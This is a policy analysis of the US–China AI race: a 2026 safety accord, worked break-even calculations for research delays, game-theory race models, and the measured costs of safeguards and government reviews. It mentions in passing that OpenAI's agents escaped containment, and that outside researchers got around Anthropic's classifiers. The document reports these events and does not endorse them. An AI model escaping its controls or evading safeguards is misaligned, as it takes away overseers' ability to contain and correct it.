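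Some of this work puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of weighing gains and losses. Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favor their own citizens only within that limit. But many critics consider defeat by China catastrophic and irreversible too. If both racing and holding back carry some risk of that kind, the limit either allows both or rules out both, and leaders still have to compare probabilities.

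### An accord with no speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable of their time, should set up four layers of control and audit:

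1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

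The four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or require it to delay a release for a fixed period. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

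As a government measure, the accord could hardly be a large mistake in a race. But the burden on each company depends on how seriously it takes the accord. Carrying out all four layers thoroughly might be a real burden, as monitoring is for OpenAI, but a company could avoid it by ignoring them. The accord therefore does poorly on the Institute for Progress' rule against putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, and a penalty would help correct that.

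The strongest argument for it is that it prepares an option. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law, which would be easier for legislators if auditors and board committees were already at work. They will be only if the companies actually put them in place.

### Does preparation stay cheap?

Critics can apply the opportunity-cost argument to preparation too. Clark, who favors the RAND strategy, concludes that keeping options open will be expensive. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* finds little support for RAND's description of Rideout as relatively low-cost and suggests that hardening and dispersing infrastructure would divert engineers and waste computing power during a race.

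The Institute for Progress is more specific about prices. The larger Center, the full-scale secure data center, a cluster for verification research and an $80 million early-warning system for new diseases would together cost about half a billion dollars in the first year, or around 2 percent of Anthropic's probable annual spending on research compute. But many of the other recommendations have no price, and 23 recommendations would take up much of Congress's limited attention. The institute responds by choosing measures that are useful anyway. Better software security and disease detection would help even if AI research never became fully automatic, so only part of their cost counts as the price of the option.

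### Pressure to use the brake

Once a government has the power to slow AI down, people who dislike AI for other reasons will want it to use that power. Krishnan's warning that safeguards create an apparatus which then expands is especially relevant here. In the example above, suppose the government always slows AI down when the danger is real but sometimes also does so when there is no danger. Each needless slowdown loses 20 points. Preparation is still better than doing nothing as long as the government makes this mistake in fewer than 39 percent of the cases without danger (7 ÷ 18). That margin is generous, but it would shrink if the race were close and a slowdown lost more points.

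The Institute for Progress replies that the pressure will come whether or not anyone prepares, and that an unprepared government will adopt cruder measures. It points to the campaign against data centers. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centers, and fourteen states were considering statewide moratoriums when the institute wrote. A moratorium on data centers holds back useful applications along with dangerous research. Thresholds agreed in advance would at least give officials a reason to resist that pressure when nobody has crossed them.

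In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues instead that a slowdown might do little harm. On this view, the American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research, and compute becomes more valuable as AI systems take over the work of researchers. If so, 20 points overstates the loss from a slowdown, and a false alarm does less harm. Parrack acknowledges that the argument might not hold if export controls fail, or if China pools its compute and the United States cannot.

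### A warning that comes too late

Automated research might also accelerate so quickly that the warning sign and the danger arrive almost together. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* makes this its main criticism of Rideout. Hardened silos worked against missiles because missiles do not improve themselves, but a country that rides out the arrival of self-improving AI may only postpone its defeat.

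People can also miss a warning that does arrive, as OpenAI did in the weeks before the July attack.

In the example, preparing beats doing nothing if the warning comes in time in more than one out of eight dangerous cases. That threshold is low, but false alarms raise it. If the warning comes in time in only half of dangerous cases, and the government slows down needlessly in one out of five safe cases, preparing loses 10.6 points on average, slightly more than doing nothing.

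Officials can reduce false alarms by accepting more late responses, or the reverse. A threshold based on harm already done gives few false alarms but triggers action only after the harm has occurred. A threshold based on how fast models are improving would trigger action earlier but would sometimes stop harmless research. Better information helps reduce both errors, which is a good reason to begin with government testers and disclosure rules. But if full automation leaves only days between the warning sign and the danger, no preparation makes waiting safe. People who expect so short a warning have a reason to slow down beforehand.

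### Whether cheap measures do enough

American emissions kept growing under the no-regrets climate policy. A government that chooses AI measures because they require little sacrifice may likewise set up committees and adopt guidelines and voluntary accords while the danger grows. It may even be worse off if voters believe, because of the accords, that someone has dealt with the problem.

Defenders answer that these are first steps. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) predicted that some ideas that seem unnecessary now will look urgent in hindsight, and a government can adopt those later only if it has the people and tools to carry them out. This answer is fair for measures that give the government an ability it lacks, such as verification, but weaker for measures that mostly restate what companies say they already do.

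Disclosure rules are an example of a measure with small regrets. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to reveal the July attack, because both laws have gaps in how they cover models used only inside a company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, including those involving internal models. It would not slow research, and officials would learn of the next escape in time to respond.

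## When a small delay is worth its risk: a worked calculation

A disclosure rule like the FRONTIER Act's takes almost no time from research, but a compulsory test that halts research takes more. To decide whether such a test is worthwhile, a government needs to know the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest fall in the chance of catastrophe from American AI that would justify a given delay.

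The calculation below is an original illustration. Its numbers are invented, except for the average lead of seven months, which is how far Chinese models have typically lagged. It covers only the case in which China is racing.

### A thousand races

Suppose a safe American win is worth 100 to the United States, a safe Chinese win 40, and a catastrophe 0, whoever causes it. Each country's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. Coming first is then worth 90 on average and coming second 36, so losing first place means losing 54 points.

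Nobody knows what the American lead will be at the finish. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with an average of 7 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. The lead is then between 1 and 13 months about two-thirds of the time, and sometimes China is ahead.

In 1,000 such races, the United States would win 878 without any delay. If it halted research for a month, it would lose the 37 of those in which its lead was shorter than a month. It would still win 841, with a safer system. China would win the other 122 with or without the delay.

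Losing 37 races at 54 points each comes to about 2,000 points. Cutting the American risk by one percentage point gains 1 point in each of the 841 races, or 841 points. Dividing 2,000 by 841 gives 2.4, so the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the American risk by more than 2.4 percentage points, from 10 percent to below 7.6 percent.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let P be the chance that the United States comes first without the delay, and s the chance that the delay loses it first place. Let x be the fall in the chance that an American system causes a catastrophe, W the value of a safe win and D the value of a catastrophe. Then:

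net gain = (P − s) × x × (W − D) − s × (value of being first − value of being second)

Setting the net gain to zero gives the break-even risk reduction:

x = s × (value of being first − value of being second) ÷ [(P − s) × (W − D)]

For the one-month halt, this is 0.037 × 54 ÷ (0.841 × 100), or 0.024.

### Longer delays and closer races

The next table gives the break-even risk reduction, in percentage points, for several delays. The last column assumes that the two countries are level on average, with the same standard deviation.

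| Halt in research | First places lost per 1,000 races (7-month average lead) | Break-even, 7-month average lead | Break-even, no average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 days | 5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 month | 37 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 6 weeks | 53 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 months | 131 | 9.5 | 33.5 |
| 6 months | 312 | 29.8 | over 100 |

A safety measure cannot remove more risk than there is, so if the American risk is 10 percent, no measure can justify a delay whose break-even is above 10 percentage points. With an average lead of 7 months, even a perfect measure is worth a halt of only about 3.1 months. If the countries are level on average, the limit is about five weeks, so the six-week test is not worth the delay however well it works.

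A six-week halt has to remove more than a third of the total risk to justify the delay. A measure that takes four or five days, the delay Scott Alexander's estimate implies for the proposed American rules, has to remove only about 3 percent. The calculation therefore supports quick measures much more strongly than long halts.

The limit also depends on how large the initial risk is. A person who thinks each side's system has only a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should reject any halt longer than about twelve days, even if the halt would make the American system perfectly safe. Much of the disagreement over a six-week test among people who agree about China could come from different estimates of this risk.

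Uncertainty about the lead matters less than one might expect. If the standard deviation is 3 months instead of 6, the break-even for a one-month halt falls to 0.7 points because very close races are rare. If it is 12 months, the break-even is 2.2 points, slightly lower than the original example, because the possible leads are so spread out that few fall between zero and one month.

### How dangerous each side's system is

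The following table returns to the 7-month average lead and a one-month halt, and varies the chance that each country's system causes a catastrophe.

| American risk | Chinese risk | Value of being first | Value of being second | Break-even, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 50% | 90 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 36 | 0.6 |
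| 50% | 50% | 50 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 64% | 10% | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Delay is easier to justify when the American system is more dangerous, because finishing first is worth less to a country whose own system may well cause a catastrophe. If the American risk is 50 percent and the Chinese risk is 10 percent, a one-month halt needs to lower the American risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the American risk is 64 percent, finishing first is worth the same as finishing second. Above that, the United States would be better off finishing second, so a delay would help even if it made nothing safer.

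A careless rival makes delay harder to justify, though not by much in this example. Raising the Chinese risk from 10 to 50 percent raises the break-even from 2.4 to 3.1 points. The break-even also depends on the value of a safe Chinese win. It is 4.0 points if that value is 0, which makes defeat as bad as a catastrophe, and 0.8 points if the value is 80. So even someone who regards defeat by China as being as bad as a catastrophe should accept a one-month halt that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent.

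*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. In the example, they could reach that position without a logical error, because being first remains the better outcome until the American risk reaches 64 percent. But tolerating a 10 percent risk when the only alternative is defeat is different from refusing a one-month delay that would halve it.

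### Regret in hindsight and regret in expectation

Suppose the one-month halt does cut the American risk from 10 to 5 percent. Over 1,000 races, it prevents 42 catastrophes, but the United States loses first place in 37 races. In about 33 of those 37, the American system would have been safe without the test, and the government would have good reason to regret the halt. On average, though, the halt gains 2.2 points per race.

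Regret in hindsight is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice for the race that actually took place, while regret in expectation is how far its average result, over every race that might have taken place, falls below the best average. The one-month halt may turn a safe win worth 100 into a defeat worth 40, so it can leave the government with a lot of regret in hindsight even though it carries no regret in expectation.

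No measure that delays research is strictly no-regret, because even an hour's delay could lose a very close race. Such a measure can still be no-regret on balance if it passes the break-even test when China is racing and does more good than harm when China is not. The second condition is usually easier to meet because there is no race to lose, so the safety gain only has to outweigh the direct expense and the wait for AI's benefits.

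### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest gap is x, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of testing or safety research removes. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available for safety work matters even if AI systems do most of it. That is a good reason to think x is above zero, but not that it is above 2.4 points, since a month spent on a badly designed test might achieve nothing.

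The calculation also leaves out the value of getting AI's benefits sooner. If waiting a month makes a safe win worth 0.25 percent less, the break-even rises by about 0.2 points. This correction is small for a one-month halt, but it would be larger for people who expect AI to cure diseases quickly.

The calculation treats the American system as equally dangerous in every race, although developers probably take more risks when a rival is close behind. Suppose the American risk is 50 percent in races with a lead of less than a month and 10 percent in the rest. A one-month halt loses first place only in the close races, so each loss then counts for 14 points instead of 54, and the break-even falls from 2.4 to 0.6.

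The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once somebody comes first. China might still build its own system after an American win, and that system might cause a catastrophe too. If both countries finish their systems whatever happens, and either system can destroy everything of value, the one-month halt breaks even at 2.2 points however dangerous the Chinese system is. The United States can't escape the Chinese risk by winning, so that risk is no longer a reason to hurry, though it does reduce the total good that American caution can do.

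In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how large that last effect could be. In Gan's economic model, a leading country pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research while its rival races on. The pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the danger ends when the first system is finished. If the rival's system remains dangerous until it too is finished, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats them as illustrative, so the contrast between the two results is more informative than the percentages themselves.

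AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from or steal. In Gan's model, this effect lets a country six months ahead halt for twelve months before its rival catches up. The effect is much smaller when the lead is short, because a rival close behind has little left to copy. By a simplified version of the formula, a country one month ahead can halt for only about 1.1 months before its rival catches up. A one-month halt loses first place only when the lead is about a month or less, so the effect hardly changes the break-even.

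Finally, the calculation assumes that the government fixes the length of the delay in advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In one equilibrium, the leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If a government could watch China closely enough, it could do the same and end a halt just before it lost first place, which would avoid all 37 losses in the example. But the government would need very good intelligence, and a test that stopped halfway might have removed little risk.

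### Buying safety with a lead

In the worked example, only the United States makes a choice. Game theorists have built models in which every competitor chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others are choosing too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. The worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.6, because a safe Chinese win is worth 40 percent as much as a safe American one.

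Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. To overtake the leader, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2. Losing to the leader is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the other team has no reason to overtake.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That is better than the 0.24 it would get by losing, so it would cut safety to overtake the leader. The leader can be fully safe only with a lead of at least 0.6. In this model, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, but a leader that chooses more safety than its lead allows will lose to a less careful team.

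Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always makes disaster less likely, and that more teams usually make it more likely. They also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the model's formulas give a 17 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 48 percent if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams and no information, the chance is 67 percent.

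These numbers depend on how much safety slows a team down compared with the differences in capability between teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the 48 percent falls to 6 percent, because the leader is usually far enough ahead to be fully safe. The argument that safety slows teams down too little to matter amounts to assuming the wider range, but the model provides no evidence about which range is realistic.

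*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner donates half its prize to causes, and every company values the donated money at 80 percent of the same amount in its own prize money. Effective enmity then falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and a leader ahead by 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. Making second place less bad can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead. This result does not show whether two hostile governments would trust such a promise.

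### The safety tax

A safety tax is the performance, speed or money given up to make an AI system safer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask what happens to this tax when computing power becomes cheaper. In their model, each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and a disaster harms everyone.

The most important number in the model measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If this number is 1, doubling both amounts of compute leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. If it is 2, doubling both cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by 29 percent, so a 10 percent risk becomes nearly 14 percent. Competitors then have to spend a growing share of their compute on safety to keep the risk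 from rising, and cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous.

The model also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* in how it determines the winner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a tiny sacrifice can be decisive. Here, a competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one of two equal competitors gives up 2 percent of its performance compute, its chance falls only from 50 to about 49.7 percent. The models differ on whether a small sacrifice can decide a race because they assume different rules for winning, and neither includes a test of which rule is closer to the truth.

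Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor makes a safe outcome almost certain, because that competitor no longer has to worry about the others. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, even if it goes to a somewhat more safety-conscious competitor, because its rival may respond by cutting corners. These results come from computer solutions at many test points rather than from general proofs. They suggest that an American policy that slightly lengthens a narrow lead will not necessarily make the race safer, though a commanding lead probably would.

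### One company or a whole country

The break-even for a company acting alone can be far higher than for a rule that binds all its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates both for three competing laboratories. Both are measured in cumulative hazard, which adds up the chance of catastrophe over time. A hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance.

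Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory in a race would accept the delay only if it lowered hazard by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. One reason is that the laboratory counts only its own third of the harm its speed might cause. The larger reason is that slowing down reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize.

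The factor of 33 comes largely from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that each laboratory would put half of its compute into research. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it fits the reluctance of companies like Anthropic to pause alone.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) contains the most pessimistic of these models. Two countries each decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. If the system works, the first country to deploy takes almost everything, but if it fails, both suffer the same catastrophe.

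Suppose a working system is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and each country loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The system has a 90 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The country that deploys first can expect 90 − 100 − 10, a loss of 20. The other country gets nothing if the system works and loses 1,000 if it fails, so it can expect a loss of 100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers deploying to letting the other do so. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region."

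A worse catastrophe doesn't reduce the incentive to go first. If the loss is 2,000 instead, the first country expects to lose 120 and the second 200, so going first is still better by 80. Both countries' results include the catastrophe, so it cancels out when they are compared. Tan concludes that a larger danger will not deter the race, and neither will a limited disaster that serves as a warning, unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the winnings.

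The same cancellation occurs in only half of the worked calculation. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0. The value of being first falls from 90 to 80 and the value of being second from 36 to 26, so the loss from coming second is still 54. But each percentage point of risk removed is now worth twice as much, so a one-month halt has to remove only 1.2 points of risk to break even, instead of 2.4.

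Tan's result leaves this out because it compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of risk. That comparison is reasonable for two countries that are both ready to deploy, but poor for a country with a seven-month lead, which can use some of that time to make its system safer. Tan accepts that if monitoring showed that a rival was far from ready, the leader could go back to weighing the danger against the benefits.

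The cancellation also fails if one country thinks its rival is more careless. Fear of catastrophe then becomes a reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium." In the worked example, if the Chinese risk is 50 percent and the American risk 10 percent, the break-even for a one-month halt never falls below about 1.8 points, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. If the two risks are equal, the break-even falls toward zero as the catastrophe gets worse. Each government is obviously tempted to believe that its own developers are the careful ones.

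*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same three outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. Each country either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which carries none. If losing control is bad enough compared with winning, pausing is in each country's own interest. A leader with a large advantage may pause even while its rival races. When the countries are nearly level, both are more likely to race.

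The result depends heavily on the assumption that a pause removes the entire 15 percent risk. With that risk on both sides, a measure this effective would justify a halt of up to 4.2 months, or 6.2 months if a catastrophe is worth −100. A measure that removed only a third of the risk would justify a much shorter halt.

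## What safety measures have cost in practice

Whether a safety measure is worth its risk depends heavily on how much time it takes from research, which the worked calculation assumed. By December 2026, developers and governments had enough experience to supply some real figures for money, staff, computing power, model performance and calendar time. Most come from the companies that bear these burdens, so it matters how each company arrived at its numbers.

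### Money and staff

People argue about spending on safety tests more than they document it. Scott Alexander's figure of 1 percent of training costs is an estimate, and developers seldom publish what they spend. They are more open about how many people worked on the tests and how many weeks the tests took.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations that defend software against attack, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. How much this slowed Anthropic's research depends on which teams they left.

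OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models before their first limited release on June 26. When the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A company with thousands of employees can do this while its other teams train the next model. A small developer might need the same few people for both jobs, in which case its research would stop during the weeks of testing.

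### Computing power

Many safeguards against misuse are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. They require extra computing power whenever someone uses the main model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this overhead was 23.7 percent of the compute needed to run the model. The classifiers also led to the refusal of an additional 0.38 percent of users' requests.

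A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that added only about 1 percent to compute and refused 0.05 percent of requests. Much of the compute saving came from having a check that uses very little compute read everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive one. The first measurement of a safety tax can therefore be a poor guide to how large it will be once engineers have worked on the measure.

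This overhead applies to the compute that serves customers, which was about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the classifiers had covered every request, the first ones would have added about 9 percent to total compute spending and the later ones 0.4 percent. Neither version stops research, but a company short of chips could have run experiments on the ones used for classifiers.

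OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents adds overhead of about 20 percent, which is a more serious burden in a race because some of the monitored activity is research. Engineers may be able to reduce this overhead too, but monitoring an agent that works for hours is a different problem from checking a short conversation for bioweapons advice.

A safeguard that uses little compute can still make a product worse. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests about computer security that were probably harmless, with a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model. After outside researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also interrupts programmers' harmless coding and debugging more often, though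 Anthropic does not give a rate.

### Performance lost and gained

Safety training can also make a model worse at other work. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of this effect. The researchers used people's ratings to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the training lowered its scores on some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. They called this an alignment tax and removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material.

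The gains were much larger. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's original training. Alignment work clearly improved the product here, but it mostly taught the model to be helpful, which companies want anyway. This result gives little reason to expect similar gains from a measure meant only to prevent misuse.

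Safeguards can still benefit a developer by letting it sell a model it would otherwise withhold. Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and it says it accepted Fable 5's false alarms to make the model's other abilities widely available. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release on September 3. A critic could answer that these companies needed the safeguards only because they had decided not to sell dangerous models without them. For a company that would sell such models anyway, safeguards add expense and bring no benefit until something goes wrong.

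### Moonshot's filtered model

The Chinese developer Moonshot provides a more direct test of how much safety measures reduce performance. Anyone can download its Kimi models, so Moonshot cannot rely on classifiers that run on its own computers or recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, released in July 2026, by telling it to attack a simulated corporate network. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American center, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

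Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version had scored 33 percent.

Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. That is a small sacrifice, but the protection was also limited, because the filtered model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. This is probably in part because hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, similarly doubt that developers can build models that are incapable of malicious hacking but still worth buying. Defenders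 also use hacking skill to find flaws in their own systems, so some of the lost capability would have been useful.

The filtering does not seem to have damaged the model badly in other ways. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on December 3 it ranked first among downloadable models on a general index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, though an unfiltered version might have led by more. Filtering happens before training, so it need not delay a release as much as reviewing the finished model would.

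### The executive order of 2026

Of the drawbacks of safety measures, American officials have argued most about delay, and in May 2026 concern about delay halted an executive order. The order was a response to Anthropic's announcement in April that an early version of Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which concerned the government's own defenses. Agencies would strengthen their networks and hire more security specialists, and the Treasury would lead a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

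The contested part of the draft was a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers could then give the government up to 90 days of access before release, so that it could find and fix flaws the model might exploit. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

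Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began. "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead," Trump told reporters, referring to the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken with the president since the previous night. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead.

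China may not have been the deciding reason. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation." Some critics of the draft asked why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws when other agencies had more experience. Others asked whether a developer that had handed a model to the American government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

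The industry was divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored the voluntary reviews. Both would have had to hand over models, so their support suggests that they found the burden acceptable. But leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, and a company used to such tests may not mind if its rivals have to undergo them too. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the opponents found allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory tests.

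Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft. They accepted that a 90-day delay is a real disadvantage in a fast race, since a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, but they thought the security was worth it. They also repeated a practical objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, all six could have been waiting at once, and a shortage of government testers could have made the wait longer than the 90-day limit.

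On June 2, Trump signed a revised version that cut the period to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, keeps the review voluntary and again rules out any compulsory license. The 30 days cover the time before a model's release to "other trusted partners," such as companies that defend critical infrastructure, so the public could wait longer if those partners have the model to themselves for a while.

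deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, disagreed about whether 30 days was right. Kit Conklin thought that the order struck the right balance between safety and staying ahead of China. Raul Brens Jr. asked whether 30 days was enough, since the government had needed about 60 just to organize a response to Mythos. Tess deBlanc-Knowles expected the order to save developers some work, because they would no longer have to invent a process for each dangerous model, but could also imagine a company rushing a model to market instead of waiting.

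### How long the delays have been

The first long interruption after the signing came from export controls, not the voluntary review. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used those controls to bar foreigners from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 approved customers at the government's request. It released them broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The table compares these episodes with the two pauses that followed the escapes of OpenAI's agents.

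| Episode in 2026 | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 days | Public access |
| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 | 14 days, for the first organizations to regain it | Access for trusted organizations |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Access for all but about 20 customers |
| OpenAI's pause after the July attack | 14 days | One stage of training, for models it was preparing to release |
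| OpenAI's pause after the September escape | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The government's interventions held up access, but there is no sign that they stopped either company from training new models. Accidents did stop training, so for someone worried about the race to build the most powerful system, OpenAI's 25 days of pauses are more worrying than Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5. Access also matters, because customers use these models for their own research.

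Release delays can also be expensive for the company. GPT-5.6 could have gone on general sale on June 26, and GPT-6 Astra replaced it as OpenAI's flagship 69 days later. The restriction took up 13 of those days, nearly a fifth of the model's time as the company's best product. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the full 69 days. If every model waited 90 days, each would reach the public 90 days late and the delay would not grow, but halting research for six weeks before each of four models would set research back 24 weeks in total.

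The withdrawal of Fable 5 seems to have improved safety very little. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes Stamos as saying that, for a government that wants to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do." On these facts, the withdrawal was a mistake whether or not China is racing, because it had drawbacks and almost no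 benefit.

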